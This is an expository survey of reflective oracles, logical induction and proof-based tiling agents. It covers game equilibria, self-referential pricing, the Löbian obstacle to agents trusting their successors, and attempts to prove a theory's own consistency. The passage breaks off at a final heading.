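The agent never runs E. Its whole program is a single oracle call, so it always stops, and other machines can include it in their simulations. This prevents programs from simulating each other in an endless regress.

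### Several agents and Nash equilibrium

Suppose both players in Matching Pennies choose this way, and each knows the other's program. If both were deterministic programs that could predict each other, no outcome would be consistent. If the first player chose heads, the second would foresee it and choose tails, but the first would foresee that and choose tails too.

Let action 1 be heads, and let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. A win has utility 1 and a loss 0.

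1. For the first player, heads wins with probability b and tails with probability 1 − b. So its machine E₁ returns 1 with probability (b − (1 − b) + 1)/2, which is b.
2. For the second player, heads wins with probability 1 − a and tails with probability a. So its machine E₂ returns 1 with probability 1 − a.
3. If b is above 1/2, the oracle must tell the first player to choose heads, so a = 1. Then E₂ never returns 1, the oracle tells the second player to choose tails, and b = 0, a contradiction.
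4. If b is below 1/2, then a = 0 and b = 1, which is also a contradiction. So b = 1/2.
5. If a were not 1/2, the oracle would have to give the second player a definite answer, and b would be 0 or 1. So a = 1/2 too.

This is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium in any game with finitely many players and two actions each. The agents do so because the oracle recommends an action with positive probability only if no other action is better given what the other players do, which is the definition of an equilibrium. Conversely, for every Nash equilibrium of such a game, some reflective oracle makes the agents play it.

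Game theory usually starts with a list of players and lets them choose probabilities for their actions. This model treats an opponent as a program, like any other part of the world, and the probabilities come from the oracle. The strongest argument for reflective oracles is that they allow agents to reason about others as capable as themselves, without placing any agent on a higher level than another.

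The equilibrium need not be a good one. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, E always favors defection, so both agents defect. Levine's two programs, which search for proofs about each other, cooperate in the same game. The oracle agents defect because they follow *causal decision theory*, which means each agent compares its two actions while holding the other's behavior fixed, even if both run the same program.

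### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

Reflective oracles also help with learning. *Solomonoff induction* is an idealized method for predicting a sequence of bits. It considers every program that might be producing the sequence and gives shorter programs more weight. No program can carry out this method, so the method is not among the programs it considers, and it is not guaranteed to succeed in a world that contains it.

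*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) replaces the programs with oracle machines. The new predictor is also an oracle machine, so its hypotheses can include worlds that consult it. One such world always produces the bit to which the predictor gives the lower probability, as Syrakos's device lit the bulb that the predictor had not announced. The predictor learns to give each bit a probability of 1/2. The world has to query the oracle for the less likely bit, and the oracle answers at random.

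Kusum (2026) shows in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* that this predictor can also learn a rule that covers only part of a sequence. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while an adversary picks the odd-numbered bits. Kusum cites an earlier result that the adversary can keep the ordinary predictor from ever becoming reliably confident about the even bits by using its forecasts to pick the odd ones. The reflective predictor's probability for the correct even bit approaches 1 whatever the adversary does. A normalized version of the ordinary predictor can learn such fixed rules too, but Kusum's result also covers rules that give only probabilities for the next bit. Whether the ordinary predictor can learn those is still an open question.

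### Questions about outputs only

A reflective oracle answers questions about what machines return, not about whether sentences are true or provable. These two kinds of question differ when a machine might run forever. For example, let C be a machine that searches for a contradiction in Peano Arithmetic and returns 0 if it finds one. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, C never returns anything.

Fallenstein and colleagues extend their conditions to machines that may run forever. O must still answer 1 if M returns 1 with probability above p, but it is required to answer 0 only if that probability would be below p even with every endless run counted as a 1. Suppose a machine returns 1 with probability 0.5, returns 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise runs forever. O must answer 1 for thresholds below 0.5 and 0 for thresholds above 0.7, but it can give either answer for thresholds between 0.5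 and 0.7. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes this as redistributing the probability of not halting. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires the oracle to answer as if the machine returned 1 with one particular probability in that range.

If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, C's entire probability is of this kind, so O may answer 0 to every query about it, as it would if C had found a contradiction. Leike and colleagues prove more generally that no machine can use an arbitrary reflective oracle to determine which programs halt.

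A reflective oracle therefore cannot replace a truth predicate and does not remove the Löbian obstacle. An agent can ask the oracle how likely its successor is to open a valve within a thousand steps, because a machine can simulate a thousand steps and stop, but it has no reliable way to ask whether the successor will ever open the valve.

### Many oracles and the need to share one

More than one oracle can satisfy the conditions. For example, a machine might query the oracle about whether the machine itself returns 1 with probability above 1/2, then return the oracle's answer. The oracle may always answer 1, always answer 0, or answer 1 half the time. The machine is the counterpart of Kripke's truth-teller, which is true in some fixed points, false in others, and neither in the rest.

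The average of two acceptable oracles may be unacceptable. If O answered 1 three quarters of the time in this example, the machine would return 1 with probability 0.75, and O would have to always answer 1. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* points out that, partly for this reason, there is in general no continuous way to choose an oracle as the machines change. Suppose a machine asks the same question about itself and returns 1 with probability s + 0.1 if the answer is 1 and s − 0.1 if it is 0. O must answer 0 if s is below 0.4 and 1 if s is above 0.6. Under any rule for choosing an oracle, the probability that O answers 1 must change abruptly somewhere in between, so a tiny change in a program can greatly change what it does.

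The jumps would matter less if all agents could rely on the same choice, but the most serious objection is that agents may use different oracles. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and both want to pick the same side. One reflective oracle tells both to keep left, and another tells both to keep right. If the drivers use different oracles, they collide. Both oracles still satisfy the reflection conditions, because each answers only questions about machines that use that same oracle. The first driver has correctly learned what the second would do with the first driver's oracle, but the second is using a different one.

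The agents can predict each other only because they already share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues describe it as selecting a "commonly-known fixed point" for the players' beliefs about each other. Classical game theory also tends to assume, without explanation, that players will arrive at the same equilibrium. But a shared oracle is a stronger assumption, since it settles the equilibrium of every game the agents could ever play, all at once. The model therefore gives the oracle the special status that it removes from the players.

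Agents whose oracle calls are independent have no common signal to coordinate their choices unless the world provides one, as a traffic light does for drivers taking turns at a crossroads. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* therefore constructs a version of the oracle that matches *correlated equilibria*, in which the players' random choices may depend on each other. The set of correlated equilibria is convex, which makes this version easier to analyze.

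Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano do not claim that anyone could build such agents. They assume a shared oracle by including it in the laws of the agents' world, and they accept that real agents have limited computing power. They argue that an ideal model can still help to separate the difficulties caused by this limit from those caused by being part of the world one reasons about. Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2015) in *Forum Digest*, likewise says that reflective oracles "aren't a complete solution" to the problem of predicting a world that contains the predictor, but calls them a useful model. That seems fair, since the model shows that mutual prediction is consistent but not how agents could achieve it.

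*Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a computable variant that answers only about machines that stop soon enough. The full model gives its agents unlimited computing power, and *Embedded Agency* objects that such agents know every consequence of their beliefs. In their 2015 talk on Solomonoff induction, Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor also conceded that the real world contains no reflective oracles, and that real systems predicting each other will have to be uncertain even about mathematical facts.

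## Logical induction, which learns beliefs about itself

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. Take the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it is provable in arithmetic, so a reasoner who follows the laws of probability must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. If it is false, the reasoner must give it a probability of 0. These laws therefore rule out the sensible answer for anyone who hasn't computed the digit, which is about 10%.

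*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a standard for reasoners with limited time. Such a reasoner can't have coherent beliefs today, so the standard requires its beliefs to improve from day to day, though none ever has to be final. This also applies to its beliefs about its own beliefs. Levine presents the proposal as an answer to a shortcoming of programs that cooperate by searching for proofs. Such a program has a limited budget for finding a proof, and it can't treat an unfinished proof as likely to succeed.

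The standard adapts the betting argument for coherence. Garrabrant and colleagues consider the original argument too strict, because a bookmaker who has computed the digit of π can always beat a reasoner who hasn't. They therefore limit the bookmaker's computing time and the amount it may risk, and count the reasoner as irrational only if such a bookmaker can win an unlimited amount.

### The market and its traders

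We can picture the reasoner as running a market in sentences. A share of a sentence φ is worth 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. On day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ and has to buy or sell at that price. A price of 0.75 means the reasoner gives φ a probability of 75%.

Two kinds of program interact with this market. A *deductive process* releases a finite list of theorems each day and never withdraws one. On day n it might release every theorem that Peano Arithmetic (PA) can prove in at most n characters. A *trader* produces an order each day for how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, depending on the prices up to and including that day's. An *efficient* trader computes its order for day n in time that grows no faster than some polynomial in n.

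Some sentences are never proved or refuted, so the definition needs another way to value a trader's shares. A world is *plausible* on day n if it makes every sentence true or false, respects "and", "or" and "not", and agrees with all theorems released so far. A trader *exploits* the market if its net worth, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, is bounded below but not above. A market meets the *logical induction criterion* if no efficient trader exploits it, and a computable market that meets the criterion is a *logical inductor*.

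Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share every day. Until the theorem appears, the trader risks $0.50 a day, which adds up to a finite total. After that, each new share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains $0.50 a day without limit. A logical inductor must therefore raise the price.

Traders can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. If "PA is consistent" and its negation each cost 0.3, a trader can buy both for 0.6 and hold a pair worth 1 in every plausible world. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that the definition uses worlds because, if shares paid out only on proof, the market would be estimating whether a sentence is provable. Shares in both sentences would then be worthless, although one of the sentences is true.

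Proofs of the criterion's many consequences usually describe a trader who would get rich if the consequence failed. For example, if a price kept moving below 0.4 and back above 0.6, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price converges. The limiting prices are coherent for a similar reason.

The inductor also learns patterns long before proofs are available. For a fast-growing function f, let Gₙ be equivalent to "Gₙ has no proof of f(n) or fewer characters". If PA is consistent, each Gₙ is provable, because PA can check every candidate proof of up to f(n) characters, but every proof of Gₙ is longer than that. Garrabrant and colleagues show that the price of Gₙ on day n still approaches 1. A trader who bought Gₙ whenever it cost less than 0.99 would eventually profit on every share, without using any explanation of why the sentences are true. They compare the inductor to the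 mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

The main argument for the criterion is that many desirable properties follow from it. Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 that they or earlier writers wanted in such a reasoner. They designed their algorithm to have only two of these, computability and resistance to efficient bookmakers, and proved that it has ten more.

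### The daily liar

For each day n, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence Lₙ with Lₙ ↔ Pₙ('Lₙ') < 0.5. Lₙ is therefore true exactly when its own price on day n is below 0.5. The circularity remains despite the date, because the price on day n is the reasoner's belief about Lₙ and also determines whether Lₙ is true.

If the price is 0.4, Lₙ is true and a buyer gains 0.6 per share. If the price is 0.6, Lₙ is false and a seller gains 0.6 per share. Lₙ is also false at exactly 0.5, where a seller gains 0.5. So a trader who buys one share whenever the price is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise gains at least 0.5 every day, whatever price the reasoner sets. The same strategy let a bookmaker profit from Alice at any credence she could adopt. No market could meet the criterion if it covered such traders.

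Garrabrant and colleagues exclude them by requiring every order to vary continuously with the prices. The table compares the trader above with a continuous one that orders 100 × (0.5 − price) shares, capped at one share bought or sold.

| Price of Lₙ | Lₙ is | Trader with a sharp threshold | Continuous trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | true | buys 1, gains 0.6 | buys 1, gains 0.6 |
| 0.499 | true | buys 1, gains 0.501 | buys 0.1, gains about 0.05 |
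| 0.5 | false | sells 1, gains 0.5 | does not trade |
| 0.501 | false | sells 1, gains 0.501 | sells 0.1, gains about 0.05 |
| 0.6 | false | sells 1, gains 0.6 | sells 1, gains 0.6 |

The continuous trader's order passes through zero as it changes from buying to selling, so the reasoner can choose a price at which the trader neither buys nor sells. Such a price would exist even if the order changed a million times faster as the price changed.

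Continuous traders can force the price toward 0.5. If the price were below 0.49 on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on those days, shrink its orders to zero as the price rises from 0.49 to 0.495, and gain more than half a dollar per share. To keep its risk bounded, the trader would wait for earlier shares to pay out before buying more. Another trader could profit similarly by selling above 0.51. The same argument works for any distance from 0.5, so the price of Lₙ on day n converges to 0.5.

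If the threshold is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the price converges to 0.8. On some days it is slightly below 0.8 and the sentence is true, and on others it isn't. No efficient trader can find a pattern in these days that it could profit from. Under the reflection schema for probabilities, the system's error about itself could be infinitesimal, but here the difference between the price and the threshold is an ordinary number that anyone with enough computing time can check afterward. The price of about 0.8 is only the belief for that day. Once the deductive process has released the result, the sentence's later prices go to 0 or 1.

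Because of continuity, traders can respond to the price of Lₙ only with finite precision, so a small enough change in the price makes almost no difference to what they do. The reflection schema for probabilities and the conditions on reflective oracles also avoid paradox by withholding exact values. In logical induction, though, the restriction applies to the traders who test the beliefs. The language can still express exact claims about prices, and the deductive process still uses classical logic.

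The trader this rule bans would profit whatever price the reasoner chose, so its profits are not evidence that the reasoner chose badly. Garrabrant and colleagues add that something like continuity is strictly necessary for a market to have accurate beliefs about itself. They mention an alternative in which traders never see prices and can only sample truth values at random, with probabilities given by the prices. That would be closer to how a reflective oracle answers.

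### Prices at which traders gain almost nothing

Continuity also makes it possible to build a logical inductor. The orders depend on the day's prices, but the reasoner has to take the orders into account when it sets those prices. For a single trader, the algorithm gets around this circularity as follows.

1. Take the trader's order for day n. It is a continuous function from prices to numbers of shares, and it involves only finitely many sentences.
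2. Define a rule for adjusting prices: add the number of shares ordered to the old price, and replace any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1.
3. The rule is continuous and turns each list of prices between 0 and 1 into another such list. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it leaves some list of prices unchanged.
4. At those prices, the trader can be buying a sentence only if its price is already 1, and selling it only if its price is already 0. Neither trade can make money, so the trader gains nothing in any world.
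5. These prices may be irrational numbers. The algorithm therefore tries lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ in every world. Continuity guarantees that such a list exists.

The trader's gains over all days are then below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., which is 1.

Adding up several traders' orders combines them into one trader. Suppose one trader wants to buy 0.7 − p shares of a sentence at price p, and another wants to buy 0.1 − p. If the first has weight 1/2 and the second 1/4, their combined order is 0.375 − 0.75p, which is zero at p = 0.5. At that price, the first buys 0.1 shares after weighting and the second sells 0.1, so they trade with each other and take nothing from the reasoner.

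The criterion covers infinitely many traders, so the algorithm lists them and adds the trader in position k to the pool on day k. No program can always tell whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm builds the list by pairing every program with every polynomial. It stops the program in each pair if the program runs longer than the polynomial allows.

One trader's heavy losses could offset another's winnings, so the pool includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. The algorithm shrinks a copy's orders whenever they could make it lose more than its budget in some plausible world. The copy of trader k with budget b has weight 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ, so all the copies together can never lose more than $2. If any trader could exploit the market, one of its copies would make unlimited gains, and so would the whole pool. But the algorithm treats the pool as a single trader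 and sets prices that keep its gains below $1. Hence no efficient trader exploits the market.

The proofs that self-referential probabilities and reflective oracles exist also use fixed-point theorems, but they don't provide a program for computing either. A logical inductor's prices are computable because each day's problem involves finitely many sentences and allows a small error. The search for these prices is still far too slow for practical use.

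### What the inductor knows about its own prices

Suppose we ask the inductor each day whether its price for some sentence is between 0.7 and 0.8. The *introspection theorem* says how accurate its answers become. Let φ₁, φ₂, ... be sentences that a program can write down efficiently, and let aₙ and bₙ be the ends of the interval for day n, which may change over time. For any efficiently computable margins δₙ that shrink to 0, there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

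- If Pₙ(φₙ) is inside the interval by more than δₙ, the price of "aₙ < Pₙ('φₙ') < bₙ" is above 1 − εₙ.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the interval by more than δₙ, the price of that sentence is below εₙ.

Suppose the margin is 0.01 on some late day. If the inductor's price for φₙ is 0.75, the inductor is nearly certain that the price is between 0.7 and 0.8. If the price is 0.85, the inductor is nearly certain that it is not in that range. If the price is 0.705, the theorem guarantees nothing, because the price is within 0.01 of the boundary.

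The margin comes from the continuity rule. A trader can base its orders on the price of φₙ and the price of the claim about it, so it can buy the claim when the claim is true but underpriced. But the trader can't switch from buying nothing to buying a full share when the price of φₙ is exactly 0.7. It has to increase its order gradually over a range of prices, and within that range it may be unable to correct the inductor.

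The liar sentence shows why the theorem needs a margin. As with the probabilistic liar G, an inductor that was nearly certain that its price for Lₙ was below 0.5 would have to set that price near 1. An inductor can be unsure whether the price of Lₙ is above or below 0.5 only when the price is within the margin, and the price ends up there.

Cieśliński and colleagues found that adding positive or negative introspection as an axiom makes their theory of probability inconsistent. A logical inductor comes close to having both, because it learns to recognize high prices as high and low prices as low. It avoids the contradiction because its knowledge is approximate and learned, so it never has to be certain of a general law about itself.

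The theorem only covers a sequence of questions in the long run, however. It doesn't guarantee that the inductor is right on day 1,000 about its price for one particular sentence, which depends on whether it has already learned how statements about that price relate to the price itself. A hospital program built this way would eventually report its confidence in its diagnoses accurately, but nobody could tell from the theorem whether today's report is accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem about the inductor's trust in its own later prices requires a similar tolerance.

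### Guarantees without dates

A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. If we set all its prices on day 23 to zero, it would still be a logical inductor. Each trader can order only a limited number of shares that day, so its extra gains are finite, and the criterion forbids only unlimited gains. The same holds for any finite number of days, so no finite test of a system's beliefs could show whether it is a logical inductor.

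Even an unaltered inductor can temporarily violate simple laws of probability. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which, on day 17, the price of "φ and ψ" is 0.12 but the price of ψ alone is 0.01. Dividing the first price by the second, as the usual definition of conditional probability requires, gives φ a probability of 1,200% given ψ. They cap such results at 100%.

We also can't compute in general how long the errors will last. Suppose a program could compute, for every sentence φ and every ε > 0, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is provable. We could then decide whether a given φ is provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof of φ and one for an ε and a day, later than the day computed for that ε, on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or lower. If φ is provable, the first search succeeds. If it isn't, the limiting price of φ is below 1, so the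 second succeeds. But no program can decide provability in PA, so the program we supposed can't exist.

This argument works because an inductor never becomes certain, in the limit, of a sentence that its theory can't prove. Suppose the theory does not refute a sentence, but the sentence's price falls toward 0. A trader could then buy one share at 1/2, another at 1/4, another at 1/8 and so on. The trader would spend at most 1 in total and own more and more shares, all of which would pay out in some plausible world. The same reasoning applies to selling shares of a sentence that the theory does not prove but whose price rises toward 1.

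The inductor therefore stays open-minded about claims that something will never happen. Suppose a successor will never open a valve, but PA can't prove this. The inductor doesn't become certain of it, however long the valve stays shut. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability the inductor assigns on day n to the valve opening within f(n) steps approaches 0. This may be enough for an engineer, but the limiting beliefs still violate the Gaifman condition. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a result by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computable process can approach beliefs that meet this condition, satisfy a weak form of coherence and also remain open-minded about unsettled sentences.

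The algorithm also can't focus its computation on valves for someone who cares only about the valve, because it finds patterns by trying every efficient trader in turn.

Garrabrant and colleagues concede most of this. They compare their algorithm to Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable, but whose method of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is common in statistics and machine learning. They suggest testing whether a version with a limited subject, a few simple traders and approximate prices would learn logical patterns well in practice. They also note that earlier algorithms already had coherent beliefs in the limit. Logical induction adds the ability to learn some statements faster than they can be proved. For example, the inductor comes to believe each Gₙ by day n, while a proof would take f(n) or more days.

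That is a good answer to the objection that the theory doesn't cover finite times, but only for patterns the inductor has already learned. A designer can't use the criterion to determine whether a system's beliefs about itself are accurate today. But the theory does include a proof that a computable reasoner can form accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without running into the liar paradox.

### Averages and limits of logical inductors

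If the criterion describes good reasoning, a weighted average of two good reasoners' beliefs need not be good. *the set of logical inductors is not convex* shows this, answering a question from the researcher Sam Eisenstat. Let Lₙ be the daily liar for one inductor. We can build a second inductor with the same deductive process, but give its traders enough time to compute the first one's prices. These traders can work out whether Lₙ is true, so the second inductor's price for Lₙ gets close to 1 when Lₙ is true and 0 when it is false, while the first inductor's price gets close to 0.5.

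The average of the two prices is then near 0.75 when Lₙ is true and near 0.25 when it is false. An efficient trader can tell from the average whether Lₙ is true, buy at 0.75, sell at 0.25 and gain about 0.25 each time. Averages of reflective oracles can fail too. The example also shows that Lₙ is paradoxical only for the inductor it mentions. Similarly, a bystander could answer the question that the program in the opening example could not.

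The prices that a logical inductor approaches in the limit are coherent and give every theorem probability 1. Yet a market that used these limiting prices every day would not be a logical inductor. The definition requires computable prices, which these are not, and *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows that an efficient trader could also exploit such a market.

The proof uses a branching tree of unsettled sentences, such as "the first m bits of the string are 0110...", with one sentence for each of the 2ᵐ possibilities. Exactly one sentence at each level is true, so the limiting prices at that level add up to 1, and at least one sentence costs no more than 1/2ᵐ. At level 10, that is 1/1,024, so a trader who spends 1/32 gets at least 32 shares. At level 20, spending 1/1,024 buys at least 1,024 shares. If the trader continues at every tenth level, it spends less than 0.04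 in total. For each purchase, there is a plausible world in which that sentence is true, so the trader's possible wealth has no ceiling. The prices never change, so the trader has as long as it needs to find the cheap sentences. An actual inductor avoids this because its prices respond to orders, so it would raise the price before selling so many shares cheaply.

It seems odd for a standard of rationality to reject the beliefs that rational reasoners approach. Defenders reply that this trader never has to collect any money. It grows richer only in increasingly unlikely worlds, and each purchase is a fair bet according to the limiting probabilities. They have proposed a weaker criterion, under which a trader must actually make the money, and unchanging prices can satisfy it. They also report, from unpublished work, that any pricing method that meets the weaker criterion for every deductive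 process also meets the original one.

If that is right, the choice between the two criteria does not affect an algorithm that has to learn from whatever theorems it receives. The choice matters only for prices tailored to one theory in advance. The limiting prices are tailored in this way because they already reflect everything the deductive process will ever release.

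## Proof-based agents that justify each successor separately

A logical inductor becomes reliable about itself only in the long run, and nobody can compute when. If the axioms are true, a proof's conclusion is reliable as soon as the proof is found, and a simple checker can confirm every step. This matters most for actions an agent can't undo, such as replacing its own code. A logical inductor can correct a bad price the next day, but an agent that installs a bad successor may no longer exist to correct the mistake.

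Proof-based designs therefore keep classical proofs and leave self-reference unrestricted. They reduce what each proof has to establish. An agent needs only a separate proof for each successor when that successor comes up, rather than one proof, found in advance, that all later proofs will be correct.

### Where the Löbian obstacle comes from

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, study agents that approve the construction of agents much like themselves. They call this *tiling* because the design repeats like tiles. Suppose agent A reasons in a theory T that includes Peano Arithmetic (PA), and takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. A considers building B, which has the same theory and rule. Let Safe(a) mean that taking action a does no harm.

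1. By inspecting B's design, A can prove that B takes an action a only if □Safe(a).
2. To approve B, A has to prove that B takes an action a only if Safe(a).
3. The missing step is □Safe(a) → Safe(a), for every action a that B might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this step for a given action only if it already proves Safe(a).

In general, A can approve B only by working out for itself what B will do or which of B's possible actions are safe. That defeats the purpose of building a more capable successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff want A to reason about B's actions only in general terms, because a successor whose every action A can predict is hardly smarter than A.

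Adding the missing step to T as an axiom about T's own proofs would let T prove that every action is safe. For example, let a be the action of opening a floodgate above a town. If T contains □Safe(a) → Safe(a), then T proves Safe(a) by Löb's theorem, so the agent has a proof that it may open the floodgate.

A subtler attempt replaces safety with a looser condition, under which an action is acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. An agent could then approve a successor that acts only on proofs of acceptability, because any action with such a proof is acceptable. But T then proves "if a is provably acceptable, then a is acceptable" for every action a, so by Löb's theorem every action is acceptable, including opening the floodgate. The condition is a version of Henkin's sentence, which is provable for the same reason.

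### Parametric polymorphism

A tower of theories avoids the obstacle by giving each successor a weaker theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for ways to let every generation use the same one. Their main device, *parametric polymorphism*, adds to T a symbol κ for a natural number that the theory doesn't specify. The new theory, Tκ, has this axiom for every formula φ:

If κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ holds with κ − 1 in place of κ.

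In Tκ, one can therefore infer that a statement is true from the fact that Tκ proves it, but each such inference lowers κ by one. For φ = ⊥, the axiom implies that if κ > 0, then Tκ is consistent. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, because Tκ can't prove that κ > 0.

We can show that Tκ is consistent by induction on the value of κ. If κ = 0, the new axioms impose no condition, so they hold. Now suppose they hold when κ = n. Then everything Tκ proves is true when κ = n. If we instead set κ to n + 1, then κ − 1 is n, so everything Tκ proves is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. This is what the axioms assert, so they hold for n + 1 and therefore, by induction, for every value of κ.

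The agents use κ as a time limit. Each takes an action only if it can prove in Tκ that the action is safe for κ steps. Agent A can approve a successor B that uses the same rule.

1. If κ = 0, there are no steps in which building B could do harm.
2. If κ > 0, every action B takes comes with a proof in Tκ that it is safe for κ steps. By the axiom, it is safe for κ − 1 steps.
3. Building B takes one step, which A can check directly. Together with the κ − 1 steps that follow, this makes κ.
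4. So Tκ proves that building B is safe for κ steps, and A may build it.

B and every later agent can approve their own successors by the same argument. No agent learns anything about κ, so none can learn that it has run out. An outsider can set κ to any number n and conclude that the agents are safe for n steps. Since this works for every n, the agents are safe at every step.

The agents themselves can't draw that conclusion. They can't even rule out κ = 0, in which case their proofs guarantee nothing. So Yudkowsky and Herreshoff present the device as a technical success, not a realistic set of beliefs. It is unclear what κ would represent to the agent, or what it would mean for a rational agent to believe Tκ.

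Their other device uses an endless chain of theories in which each trusts the next one up. To prevent a theory from using the chain to endorse itself, every statement of trust carries a condition that PA can verify for each particular number but not for all numbers, such as "n does not code a contradiction in standard set theory". Each theory proves that it would be inconsistent if the condition always held, and therefore that the condition fails for some number. With this example condition, the agents tile, but they believe that standard set theory is contradictory.

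### Chocolate and good successors

James Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) gets a similar result without a new symbol, in a much simpler setting. A program can be asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose source code it is given, as its successor. The designer wants the program to take the chocolate and to accept a broad range of successors, as long as every chain of successors keeps taking the chocolate.

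Under a natural definition, a program is *good₁* if every program takes the chocolate in every finite chain that starts with it and in which each program accepts the next. Equivalently, a good₁ program takes the chocolate and accepts only good₁ programs. Let B₁ be the program that takes the chocolate and accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good₁.

If T is sound, B₁ is good₁. But it can't accept a copy of itself.

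1. To accept the copy, B₁ needs a proof in T that B₁ is good₁.
2. Since B₁ accepts whatever is provably good₁, that proof would establish, for every program Y, that if Y is provably good₁, then Y is good₁.
3. Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. By Löb's theorem, T proves that Y is good₁.
4. But T can also prove that Y is not good₁, just by running it. So T is inconsistent.

Under Payor's second definition, a program is *good₂* if it takes the chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good₂. The definition is circular, but it refers to itself only inside "provably", so the diagonal lemma gives a formula that satisfies it. Let B₂ take the chocolate and accept Y exactly when T proves that Y is good₂. Then "B₂ is good₂" amounts to "if Y is provably good₂, then Y is provably good₂", for every Y. T proves this trivially, so B₂ accepts a copy of itself.

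Like the failed definition of an acceptable action, the definition of good₂ mentions its own provability. It works because it requires the chocolate in addition to the proofs, whereas the failed definition allowed a proof to replace safety. A program that refuses chocolate is therefore not good₂, whatever T proves about its successors.

A reader objected that a circular definition might have many solutions, so that agents with different versions of "good₂" would reject each other, but later withdrew the objection. Any two versions are equivalent by Löb's theorem, because if they were provably equivalent, the proofs they call for would exist in the same cases, which would make the versions equivalent.

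An outsider who trusts T can conclude that B₂ is safe. B₂ takes the chocolate. Its successor is provably good₂, so it is good₂ and takes the chocolate too. The same holds for every later successor. Each step relies on the soundness of T, which B₂ never has to prove. B₂ also accepts B₁ and every program that B₁ accepts.

B₂ still rejects some harmless programs. Let B₃ take the chocolate and accept Y when T proves that *T proves* that Y is good₂. If T is sound, every program B₃ accepts is good₂. But B₂ accepts B₃ only if T proves that □□(Y is good₂) implies □(Y is good₂). If Y refuses chocolate, T refutes "Y is good₂", so the implication becomes □□⊥ → □⊥. By Löb's theorem, T could prove this only if it proved □⊥, its own inconsistency, which no sound theory does.

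Payor concedes that the solution is brittle. It works because the designer can insert an extra "provably" just before the successor begins its own search for proofs, and B₃ shows that a small change can break the match. Payor hopes the trick points to a broader principle, that an agent should show it will find some proof for anything that may happen, instead of trying to justify everything in advance with one proof. A forum user named Giles had proposed the basic idea 13 years earlier. The example is also easy in one respect, because every program has to take the chocolate immediately. When some agent only has to reach a goal eventually, each agent can leave the work to the next, a problem known as the procrastination paradox.

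### Proving one's own consistency

Logicians have also tried in two ways to get some self-endorsement out of a single theory. Since the 1990s, Dan Willard has constructed theories that prove their own consistency in the ordinary sense. Each includes an axiom stating that no proof from the theory's axioms, including this one, ends in a contradiction. The consistency proof is therefore one line long, and the hard part is showing that adding the axiom causes no contradiction.

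Willard's theories give up part of arithmetic to prove their own consistency. They start from operations such as subtraction and division, which never produce a number larger than their inputs. They can express that 6 × 7 = 42, but they cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. Some versions prove that every two numbers have a sum, but they prove their consistency only for a restricted style of proof that does not allow lemmas.

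Willard's theories can't prove that every two numbers have a product, which is a serious loss for an agent that reasons about programs. Under the usual ways of coding texts as numbers, the code of two joined texts is about as large as the product of their codes, so these theories can't prove that every two texts can be joined. P2, one of the three facts behind Löb's theorem, depends on joining two proofs. Willard's theories avoid the theorem because they can't prove in general that such steps are possible, but a designer would want an agent to be sure of them. An agent that has to approve a successor also needs soundness, which consistency alone does not guarantee.

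Sergei Artemov keeps all of PA and changes what counts as a proof of consistency. He treats the consistency of PA as a series of claims, one for each derivation D, that D does not end in a contradiction. PA can prove each claim by the same method. The sentences in D have some maximum complexity, and PA can define truth for sentences up to any fixed complexity, although by Tarski's theorem it can't do so for all sentences at once. PA then proves that every line of D is true by this definition, so the last line is not 0 = 1. A program can write out this proof for any given D, and PA can prove that the program always succeeds.

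The standard objection is that logicians usually state the consistency of PA as a single sentence about all derivations, which PA still doesn't prove. PA proves that for every derivation D there is a proof that D doesn't end in a contradiction. Concluding that no D ends in a contradiction would require inferring the truth of each claim from its provability, which is the reflection principle again.

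The series of proofs also gives less assurance than it seems to, because even an inconsistent theory could meet the formal requirement. If D ended in a contradiction, a program could extend D into a proof of anything, including a proof that D does not end in a contradiction. Artemov can reply that mathematicians often prove an infinite family of claims by giving a method and verifying that it works, and that the method here, unlike the trick with D, gives a reason why each derivation is harmless. That reply seems fair as an account of mathematical practice. Artemov's series resembles the definition of good₂ in that a proof is available for each case as it arises. In both, only someone who already trusts the theory can conclude that all the cases are safe.

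### Limits on proof length

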